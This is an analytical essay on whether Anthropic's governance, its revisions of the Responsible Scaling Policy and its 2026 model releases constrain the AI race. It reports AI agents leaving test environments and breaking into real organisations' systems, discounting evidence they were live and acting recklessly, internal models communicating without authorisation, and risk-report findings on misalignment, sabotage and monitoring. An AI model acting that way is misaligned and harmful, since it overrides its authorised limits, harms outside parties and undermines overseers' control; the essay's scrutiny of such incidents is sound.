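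Anthropic cites the restricted release of Mythos Preview and its choice not to build models that generate images and video as examples of its willingness to hold back. It says that not building those models let it direct computing power towards research and safety. That may be true, but research also includes making Claude more capable, and a company short of computing power could have made the same choice in order to focus on its most profitable products.

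Founder control also protects bad decisions. In August 2026 Meta, whose founder Mark Zuckerberg controls its shareholder vote, agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. Reuters noted that Meta had spent years resisting shareholders who tried to raise the issue at its annual meetings. Those shareholders wanted more caution, and the company could ignore them. Similar founder control at Anthropic will protect safety only as long as the founders are more cautious than the other shareholders.

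Investors also do not necessarily lose money by accepting such terms. Lichtenberg reports Ritter's finding that technology companies with more than one share class beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This may be because stronger companies can demand more control for their founders. Either way, investors' willingness to buy Anthropic's shares does not show that they expect it to sacrifice much profit.

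The structure also does nothing about pressure from suppliers and lenders. According to Zinner, about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due within a year of 30 September 2026. The money Anthropic raised in November covers that first year, but much larger bills come later. Even a board that does not fear its shareholders has to pay those bills, and delaying a profitable model makes that harder.

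The founders also have personal reasons to care about the company's valuation. A founder who gave away 80% of a $20 billion stake would still keep $4 billion. The trustees have no money at stake, so they are better placed to refuse a profitable release, but they know less about the models than the people who want to release them.

### The public benefit fund

Anthropic has also set aside stock for the public, placing 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, in its Public Benefit Fund. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. This is a cost to the other shareholders, who own a smaller part of Anthropic's future profits as a result.

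The fund gives the public a share of the gains but no control over the risks. Class N shares have no vote on general matters, so the fund cannot use them to elect a director or object to a release. If the fund sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, they become Class A shares, which still cannot outvote the founders. The fund also has more to give away when Anthropic's shares rise in value. It may be a good way to spread the benefits of AI, but it gives Anthropic no additional reason to slow down.

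### What would test the structure

In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) expected the listing to put increasing pressure on Anthropic's governance. So far there is no publicly known case of the trustees removing a director, or of the directors they chose outvoting the founders. The founders may have behaved as the trustees wanted, or the trustees may have been unwilling to challenge them. Anthropic's costly safety decisions do not settle the matter, because its leaders may have made them without pressure from the trust.

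OpenAI faced such a test in November 2023, when its nonprofit board, which had no duty to investors, fired Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had fired him were leaving. The board had the legal power to dismiss him but could not keep the company together afterwards. Even if Anthropic's founders never used their formal power to overrule the trustees, the trustees could face the same problem, because the company could do little without its researchers.

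Anthropic would face its hardest test if a rival released a stronger model while Anthropic had one ready to match it, but safety tests had left serious doubts about Anthropic's model. If the founders wanted to release it, the trust's directors voted to wait, and the founders and staff accepted the loss of revenue, the structure would have put safety before profit. If the founders instead asked the staff to overrule the trust, the result would show how much power the trust's board majority gives it.

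Outsiders might not hear about a dispute that didn't lead to a director's removal. Boards vote in private, and the trustees could give way, or persuade the founders to wait, without anybody announcing it. A removal would be harder to hide, because US securities rules require a listed company to report a director's departure within four business days, and to disclose any disagreement that led a director to resign.

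## Whether Anthropic keeps its published safety commitments

Outsiders can check Anthropic's written promises more easily than its board's private votes, because the company posts every version of its main safety policy with a list of changes. Critics accuse Anthropic of breaking these promises, weakening them, and letting people think they were stronger than they were, and any one of these accusations could be true without the others.

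### How the first policy worked

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023. It was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model became capable of something dangerous, such as helping people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place.

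Each set of safeguards belonged to an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 was for models that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, or that showed early signs of acting autonomously. Some safeguards were meant to stop users from getting dangerous help, and others to prevent the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it had a better idea of what such models could do.

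The policy worked in four steps:

1. Anthropic tested its models each time their effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold, and at least every three months.
2. It aimed to set the tests so that they gave a warning early, with a buffer equivalent to a sixfold increase in effective compute.
3. If a model passed the warning tests, it needed the next level's safeguards.
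4. If Anthropic was scaling up its models faster than it could meet the safety requirements for their level, it had to pause training, delay release, or both.

The fourth step is the pause commitment. If tests in March had shown that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, and the filters to prevent this would not be ready until June, Anthropic would have had to hold the model back until then, even if a rival released a similar one in April.

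The 2023 text allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic said it would consult governments before using the exception. The board could also amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

### Nine versions in three years

Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December 2026, when version 3.4 was still in force. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers every version.

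| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First policy |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Replaced fixed tests with a reasoned case that a model is far from a threshold; allowed six months between evaluations; added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes; split the AI research threshold in two; dropped a promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
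| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrowed the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Rewrote the whole policy |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarified the AI research threshold and Anthropic's freedom to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revised the AI research threshold again; limited who must see the full risk reports |

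Anthropic has also published marked-up copies showing the exact edits in the smaller recent revisions, but its version list has none for version 3.0. That version was a complete rewrite, so a marked-up copy would be hard to read. Without one, though, readers have to compare the old and new texts themselves to see what happened to the pause commitment.

Version 2.0 also widened the exception to it. If a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards and so put the world at serious risk, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because doing so would add little to the total danger. Anthropic would then have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act. This is a much lower bar than a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe, and the changelog does not mention the change.

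When it introduced version 2.0, Anthropic admitted that it had not followed the letter of the first policy in a few cases. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do, and in one area the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which seems right for the models of 2024. It also relaxed the rules it had not met, doubling the interval between evaluations and dropping the numerical buffer. It said that the short interval had led to rushed testing and that nobody could yet predict such buffers with confidence.

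### The revision before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic put version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it turned on ASL-3 safeguards. The old security standard excluded only one kind of insider from the threats Anthropic had to defend against, the highly sophisticated employee working for a foreign state. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

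Anthropic gave two reasons. It said the biological danger at this level came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and they were more likely to get one by finding a general way around its filters than by theft, so the few employees able to steal the weights added little to the risk. It also said the danger from models that automate research lay mainly in the models sabotaging work inside the company, which has little to do with theft.

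This reasoning is plausible, but the timing looks bad. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the company could have met the older standard by the release date. If it could not, it had to delay Opus 4, break the policy or change the policy, and it changed the policy, which was the only option with no commercial cost.

### What version 3.0 removed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 ended that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it says it cannot promise to follow the industry recommendations if other companies don't.

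The current version has a table of four dangers, each with a plan for the company and a recommendation for the industry:

| What AI systems can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections | Argue convincingly that individuals and small teams cannot cause a catastrophe with the model |
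| Replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses and advise governments | Make the same case for well-funded teams, probably with much stronger security |
| Sabotage important work without being told to | Report on its models' behaviour and how it monitors them | Argue convincingly that models will not do this |
| Automate or dramatically speed up research | Run ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development, test its models' alignment and safeguards | Protect models even against top-tier states and malicious insiders |

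Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation continuously for the simplest weapons danger. The gap between what it recommends and what it plans to do is widest for automated research. For that danger, Anthropic says every developer should have controls that even its chief executive could not get around, although in 2025 it exempted itself from defending against sophisticated insiders at a lower level of danger. It plans to research better security and to use AI to search its development records for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Anthropic could carry out that whole plan and still fall far short of its recommendation.

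Anthropic publishes the goals for its plan in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and calls them "not hard commitments". It says it will try not to lower goals just because it has failed to reach them. It has met at least one goal early. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that by 6 October 2026, almost three months ahead of schedule, the company had built an automated system to look for ways around its biological weapons filters. The goal was for the system to find at least as much as all the outsiders Anthropic pays to look. But Anthropic judged its own success, and it had chosen a goal it was moderately confident of reaching.

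Version 3.0 also requires a risk report every three to six months. In it, Anthropic must describe the dangers its models pose, including some models it uses only internally, and explain why the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve the report. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends largely on the claim that rivals' models are just as dangerous, the board and the Trust must also approve it. This gives the trustees a direct say in the decision that critics most worry about, although the board need only consult them before amending the rule.

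Outside review is mandatory only if a report covers a "highly capable" model (one that crosses the automated research threshold) and omits so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic and must be free to publish criticism that does not reveal confidential information.

### When Anthropic still has to delay

An appendix to the policy contains what remains of the pause commitment. Anthropic must delay developing and releasing highly capable models in two situations:

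- It has such a model or will have one imminently, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then wait until it can argue convincingly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a convincing argument for safety. It must then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

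If a single competitor adopts a better precaution that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

Suppose three rivals are about to build highly capable models, and only two can show that theirs are safe. Anthropic has no clear lead and not every competitor is careful, so the appendix does not require it to wait. The 2023 policy would have required it to wait if its own safeguards were not ready. One careless rival is now enough to release Anthropic from that obligation, in the situation where the 2023 policy mattered most.

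Anthropic also wrote that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances. Version 3.1 made it clearer that nothing in the policy prevents this, though any company can pause without a policy that allows it.

### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic mainly argues that the total danger depends on what every developer does. It says that if one pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do useful safety research. The company wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

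Anthropic also admitted that parts of its original plan had failed. It had hoped a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such trials finish, stronger models are available. Meanwhile, the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

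Finally, the higher levels might be impossible for one company to reach. Anthropic cited a RAND report's judgment that defending model weights against the top-priority operations of the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but says it rejected this because it would have defeated the policy's purpose.

It was better for Anthropic to drop the commitment openly than to keep it in name only. But the company had known in 2023 that it might not be able to meet the later levels alone, and had hoped that governments would help by the time it reached them. A pause was the obvious fallback if they did not, and Anthropic removed the obligation to pause when government help began to look unlikely.

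GovAI broadly accepts the change because it prefers honesty about constraints to commitments a company won't keep. It thinks the roadmap and risk reports make Anthropic more transparent, although they still rely largely on self-reporting. It worries that other companies will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and says the overall effect depends on how those companies react and how Anthropic carries out the new policy.

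GovAI's comparison can obscure a drawback of the new policy's honesty. If Anthropic had left its old commitment to pause in place and then failed to pause, everyone could have seen the breach. The same conduct now complies with the policy, so critics have to argue about whether the policy is good enough.

### The separate compliance framework

Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to meet legal requirements to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. California, New York and the European Union all have such rules. The RSP remains voluntary, and the company says it uses separate documents to cover legal requirements that differ from the RSP.

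Nathan Calvin criticised this document for containing nothing binding on internal use. Having two documents matters because California's law requires large developers to follow the framework they publish. If Anthropic had submitted the RSP for this purpose, the state could have penalised the company for breaking any promise in it. Instead, Anthropic can put its ambitious promises in the RSP and its enforceable ones in the framework.

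There is a reasonable case for keeping the roadmap voluntary. It would probably be much less ambitious if a state could enforce it, because a company that risks a fine every time it misses a target will set easier targets. But voluntary promises are a poor safeguard for internal use, because a model that speeds up AI research can do so before any customer has access to it.

### What the August risk report disclosed

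Anthropic published its second risk report, 186 pages long, on 14 August 2026. The report covered models up to 15 July, including an unreleased one called Model 2 that was somewhat more capable than any Anthropic had released. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low" and raised its rating for misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The blogger noted that Anthropic was less confident about automated research than before because its models had become too capable for its best tests.

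Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its misalignment rating on a chain of eight claims. One is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz accepted several of these claims for present models but doubted that the company would notice serious trouble. In one evaluation, Claude had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

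The report also revealed that for 11 months, Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges between its models and contractors without the filters that block help with biological weapons (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Because of this gap, Anthropic revised its February assessment of the risk for the worse. The gap may not have broken the exact terms of the policy, because contractors are a much smaller group than the public and the policy had allowed access controls and monitoring to replace some safeguards for trusted users since version 2.0. It is still the most serious known lapse in carrying out the policy, because these filters were the company's main example of a safeguard the policy had produced.

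Mowshowitz had been sceptical of the risk reports but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed alarming things it could have kept quiet. The disclosures are a good reason to value the reports, but they also show that Anthropic's earlier assurances about the filters were wrong, and that outsiders had no way to know this until the company told them.

### What METR questioned

METR, the independent evaluation group, had already reviewed the first risk report, from February. Anthropic had concluded that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

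METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, was more favourable about the danger. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold that was supposed to give an early warning.

A company crosses that threshold if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the rate of progress, so that two years' normal progress happens in one. In Anthropic's example, models normally improve each year by as much as a ninefold increase in effective compute would allow. Doubling that rate would mean a year of improvement equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

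In the public report, Anthropic wrote that its early indicators showed an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. The version it gave METR was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes its concession that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In Anthropic's example, that would give about 76 times the effective compute in a year, compared with 81 times for a factor of 2. "Less than 2" was accurate, but it misled readers about how close the company was to a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) adds that most of the researchers involved at both METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by July.

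Anthropic had also changed the threshold a week before the date the report covered. Under version 3.4, the threshold would not count as crossed if AI dramatically sped up progress but other factors slowed it enough to keep the overall rate constant. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold was meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, which a constant rate does not show. The change is defensible, but it made the threshold harder to cross just before an assessment that turned out to be close.

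Mowshowitz expects any frontier company to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Anthropic's subsequent actions only partly fit this prediction. On 9 November it wrote that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day, it stated in an amendment to its prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. It was still evaluating the implications. Both statements can be true because the policy counts expected doublings as well as observed ones. Anthropic could have waited for more data but did not. However, it announced the decision to investors, and two days later Zinner could find no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page.

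Outsiders can't check the forecast behind it. METR's wider study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company said publishing it could help other developers go faster. This may well be true, and a company worried about a race should want to keep such information secret, but the removal also leaves the public relying on METR's word.

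METR's independence has varied between reviews. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They expected different terms in future.

### Which charge the record supports

Anthropic has broken its promises in small ways. It has acknowledged that the late and incomplete evaluations of its first year were breaches. The missing filters may have been another. There is no public evidence that it ever carried on when the old policy required a pause.

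Anthropic has weakened its promises, but it followed its own rules in doing so, since they always let the board make changes. The Center for AI Safety's charge that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally is correct in this sense. Some of the changes, including the revisions of May 2025 and July 2026, came just before the old wording could have caused trouble for the company. Anthropic also wrote on 10 February 2026 that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, and it replaced the policy two weeks later. However, crossing that threshold would have required a written case about misalignment, not necessarily a pause, and Anthropic published a sabotage risk report anyway. People also tend to notice the faults in a rule when they are about to apply it, so the timing alone does not prove that Anthropic was avoiding its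 obligations.

The best-supported criticism is that Anthropic let people think the policy was firmer than it was. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, has reported that employees told him the policy bound the company. His account is secondhand, and the employees may have honestly misunderstood a document that their own board could change. But *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that defends the rewrite and appears to be by an Anthropic employee, admits it was "easy to get the impression" that the company was making a commitment it couldn't undo. The post argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if rivals made no similar commitments.

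In the current version of its policy, Anthropic writes that the previous one applied "without regard to" what other developers did, although since 2024 the text had allowed the company to lower its requirements because of a reckless rival. If Anthropic itself now describes the promise as unconditional, employees and recruits can hardly be blamed for having understood it that way. Some people may have joined or trusted Anthropic because of a constraint that was never as strong as they believed, though this doesn't show that anyone meant to deceive them.

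### What would show that the policy constrains Anthropic

The recent delay of a training run shows that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes slow down, but they could have done so without a policy. Better evidence that the policy constrains them would be a delay it required against their wishes, or a risk report that the board or the Trust refused to approve. The policy promises an annual outside review, which could show whether the company follows its procedures but will not assess whether the results are safe.

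Anthropic plans to publish a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The framework will provide some evidence of whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. If it contains a limit that applies even when a rival does not slow down, it will restore part of what version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy removed.

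The next risk report is due by mid-February. The policy will require a full outside review for the first time if the report withholds as much as METR found withheld in the autumn and covers a model that crosses the research threshold. The Trust could also request a full outside review whatever the report contains, as it could have in August but did not. Anthropic could avoid the mandatory review by deciding that only its future models cross the threshold, even though it has already told investors that it has met the threshold.

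## Whether its model releases speed up the race

A model can meet every requirement of the Responsible Scaling Policy and still speed up the race, because the policy is mainly about what the model can do and how well Anthropic guards it. A release shows rivals that something is possible and that customers will pay for it. It may also take some of their customers, and it brings in money for Anthropic's next model. Other developers can train models on the released model's outputs.

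### From the first Claude to Claude Code

Anthropic's first important release decision was to delay releasing Claude. It had a working version by the summer of 2022 but kept it for safety research. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November, using a model closely related to ones it already sold to developers. The public response alarmed Google, which announced its own chatbot, Bard, about ten weeks later.

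A release can therefore speed up a race even when the technology behind it is not new. If Claude would have had the same effect in August 2022 as ChatGPT had in November, Anthropic's decision to wait delayed the boom by three or four months. But a chatbot from a little-known startup might have attracted much less attention, in which case waiting made hardly any difference.

Anthropic opened Claude to customers on 14 March 2023, the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 the previous August, so the shared date doesn't by itself show that one company was responding to the other.

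The first serious quarrel about a release came after Anthropic released Claude 3 on 4 March 2024. The company reported that the largest version, Opus, beat GPT-4 on most of the standard tests it listed, and some people in the AI safety community thought the release broke a promise not to push the frontier. Gwern had understood from Amodei that Anthropic would release only second-best models. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, recalled Amodei telling him that the company would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch.

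Anthropic does not seem to have published any such promise. But two people who had spoken separately to Amodei remembered something similar, so he probably did give that impression, whether or not he meant it as a commitment. It is also unclear whether Claude 3 would have broken the promise. Anthropic compared Opus with the version of GPT-4 launched a year earlier, and acknowledged in a footnote that a newer version had higher reported scores. Opus was at the frontier, but perhaps not far beyond it.

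OpenAI released GPT-4o ten weeks after Claude 3 and made it available to free ChatGPT users. Ten weeks is probably too short to plan, train and test a new frontier model. Claude 3 may have affected when OpenAI launched GPT-4o or what it charged, but it is unlikely to be why OpenAI built it. Google had announced Gemini 1.5 Pro in February, before Claude 3 came out.

Claude Code is more likely to have changed what rivals did. Anthropic released a preview on 24 February 2025. OpenAI released a similar tool, Codex CLI, on 16 April, and Google released Gemini CLI on 25 June. A company that already has a good model can build such a tool in weeks, so both could have been responses to Anthropic. However, programmers had been using open-source tools to edit code with AI from the command line since 2023, and several companies were working on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Anthropic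 probably brought this competition forward by months rather than years.

A few months matter more for coding agents than for most products, because AI researchers use these agents to build AI. Claude Code also produces much of the heavy use that pays for Anthropic's next models. Of all the company's releases, it seems the most likely to have sped up the field.

### Mythos and Fable

In April 2026, Anthropic at first gave only a small group of partners access to Mythos Preview because the model was so good at cyberattacks. The partners could use it to find and repair flaws in their own software. Anthropic released Fable to the public in June.

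*Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) describes how awkward it looked when, within six months, Anthropic withheld its most powerful model, called for a coordinated slowdown, "released that model anyway" and filed to sell shares. The quoted phrase is slightly unfair, since the public version had safeguards that the withheld version lacked.

Restricting access to a model limits misuse but doesn't hide the model's existence from rivals. Once Anthropic described what Mythos could do, other developers knew that such skills were within reach. Keeping quiet would have avoided this but would also have left software companies without a warning.

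OpenAI does not seem to have needed the Mythos announcement to develop similar abilities. In late May, less than two months after that announcement, its staff noticed unauthorised communication by some of its internal models. OpenAI later quarantined the research model at the centre of the resulting incident, and it had presumably begun work on that model before April. This suggests that several companies were reaching similar abilities at about the same time, and is some evidence against the idea that Mythos sped up the others.

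Anthropic's releases became more frequent in the autumn. It released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Claude Haiku 5.5 in October, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. The November models came eight weeks after Amodei had asked the industry to slow down, and a day before Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. Releasing them did not break a promise, because his September essay had not committed to stopping releases, but it does show how little his call for a slower pace had changed Anthropic's schedule by then.

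Rojas notes that OpenAI and Google also kept up frequent updates, which makes it hard to tell whether a release was a reaction to Anthropic or a coincidence. If OpenAI and Google each released something every six weeks, on schedules independent of Anthropic's and each other's, there would be a 75% chance that at least one of them released something in the three weeks after a given Claude launch.

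### Agents that left their test environments

In 2026, Claude agents repeatedly left test environments and reached outside systems. Anthropic disclosed three such incidents on 30 July. In each, a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test that an outside company, Irregular, ran for Anthropic. The testers had told the models there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the test environment connected. The models lacked the safeguards that Anthropic applies to the versions it sells.

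Greg Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, and 21 other members of the House wrote to Amodei on 10 August, asking for the logs and for answers to 17 questions. They also raised a separate case in which the British government's AI Security Institute found that agents running on Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organisations during one of the institute's tests.

In its July report, Anthropic had classified the incidents as operational failures, not alignment failures. Calvin's list includes a similar statement to Congress, in which Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration. Anthropic replied to the lawmakers' questions on 24 August, and on 2 September Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient. Anthropic had not released the logs or said how often its internal models had exceeded their authorised limits in the past year. It also had not said whether it would keep pursuing recursive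 self-improvement before it had guardrails that could prevent a recurrence.

The misconfiguration explains how the models could reach the internet, but not why they attacked what they found there. Anthropic says Mythos 5 "correctly identified" that one of its planned steps would be a real attack if the environment were real, then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". The lawmakers had already asked how Anthropic could be sure what the models believed, since the published evidence seemed to consist of the models' written reasoning. Anthropic's own research had found that such reasoning often leaves out what drives a model's behaviour.

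A week later, on 9 September, Anthropic changed its explanation and disclosed a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, according to KSL's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*. It happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August because its first review, which covered 141,006 test sessions, had missed a set of them. The company now identified two recurring problems in Claude itself: biased reasoning, in which the model discounted evidence that it was on the live internet, and recklessness, a willingness to take potentially harmful actions to complete a task. Anthropic did not think the fourth incident was more severe than the others, and it gave METR broad access to investigate.

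In October Anthropic disclosed further incidents, in which its agents had tried to break into government websites during testing (Moon 2026, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*).

Anthropic defended its testing in July by saying that it tests a model before release "precisely because we don't yet know what it is capable of", as quoted in PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. That is a good reason to test, and also to make sure the test environment is closed. OpenAI, Google and Meta had similar failures over the summer, so the incidents do not show that Anthropic is less careful than its rivals.

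By the time Anthropic discovered the January incident, it had already built Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, and both had broken into real systems too. A company that builds a new model every few months can repeat a fault several times before it finds the first case. If its rivals feel they must keep the same schedule, they have less time to find their own faults.

### Speed inside the company

Anthropic can also speed up the race without releasing anything, by using its strongest models to develop the next ones. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled in a year, and this is the best evidence of the effect because the evaluators had access to internal data and staff. But the estimate covers only "well specified tasks" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), and progress on vaguer work may be slower.

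Calvin put the share of AI development tasks that Claude "leads" at 26%, a figure that is harder to interpret. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, one task after another, the work would take 74% as long, a speedup of about 1.35. That is well short of 2, so Claude must also speed up work that people lead, or other things, such as the supply of computing power, must have improved at the same time.

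Anthropic's computing deals point to more acceleration in future. The supply of advanced chips is roughly fixed in the short run, so Anthropic's purchases raise prices and mostly take capacity from rivals without adding much to the total. But over several years, spending commitments as large as Anthropic's give chipmakers and data centre builders a reason to expand, and the extra capacity would speed up the whole field. The commitments also fit the plan that Mowshowitz found in the prospectus, in which AI takes over more and more of the research.

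Some of the people doing this work worry about its pace. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) quotes Hubinger, who wrote in September that development "is quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". More than two dozen sources told Mills that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models were difficult or impossible to contain or control. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several told Mills they feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

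The sources are anonymous and the account groups two companies together, so it does not show how common these doubts are at Anthropic. But the company did not deny them. A spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

The first part of that answer also applies to a proposal Mills describes, in which companies keep their strongest models to themselves and sell only products built with them. This would make misuse by customers less likely, but it would not slow recursive self-improvement, because the company could still use the model to build its successor. Outsiders would also know less about what the model could do. Even so, rivals would still learn what had become possible. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis,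 which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years, and every other developer learned from the proof that a model could now do such work.

### What Anthropic has halted

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced several restraints at once, and news reports sometimes confused them. One was a six-week delay to the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for a model that does not exist yet. Another was a halt to general release. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described a six-week delay in releasing the latest model, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also described a paused release. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) focused on the halt to general release.

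| Activity | What Anthropic has decided |
|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next frontier model | Delayed by at least six weeks, from November to January, and for longer if safety and security have not improved enough |
| General release of new frontier models | Paused until the classifiers that detect misuse are better |
| Use of one new frontier model throughout Anthropic | Delayed and limited during further testing and work on monitoring |
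| Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | To begin only 14 days after training ends, as an experiment |
| Smaller-scale research and development | Continues |
| Sale of existing models | Continues |

Amodei tied the end of the release pause to the quality of the classifiers and gave no date. Customers will probably notice this pause first, since a model that starts pretraining in January would take months to reach them anyway.

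The 14-day wait is the only item aimed directly at recursive self-improvement. Lotz reported that it applies to each model that "advances the frontier". The wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants the law to require. It may also be too short to find a subtle fault, since Anthropic took about seven months to notice the January incident. But it establishes a rule that outsiders could later ask the company to extend.

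Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical employees from the teams that build its models to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and it is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. A hundred people is only about 2% of its staff, but probably a much larger share of the teams they are leaving. Reassigning staff is also harder to reverse quietly than changing a scheduled date.

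### How much six weeks is worth

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic is three months ahead of a rival, a full six-week delay would cut that lead in half. He also wrote that Anthropic had acted proactively, not in response to a security incident.

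The real loss should be smaller. Amodei acknowledged in a footnote that Anthropic would make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay by continuing research on a smaller scale. OpenAI, its closest rival, has also lost time. Casar wrote that by early September OpenAI had put its largest planned training run on hold while it checked its safeguards, and he asked whether Anthropic would do the same. Anthropic's delay came about three months later.

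METR's estimate helps gauge the effect of the delay. If Anthropic kept up its doubled pace for a year but made no progress for six weeks of it, it would still advance about 1.8 times as far as at the old pace (2 × 46/52). The actual delay stops much less progress than that, so Anthropic is slower than it would otherwise have been but still much faster than it was a year ago.

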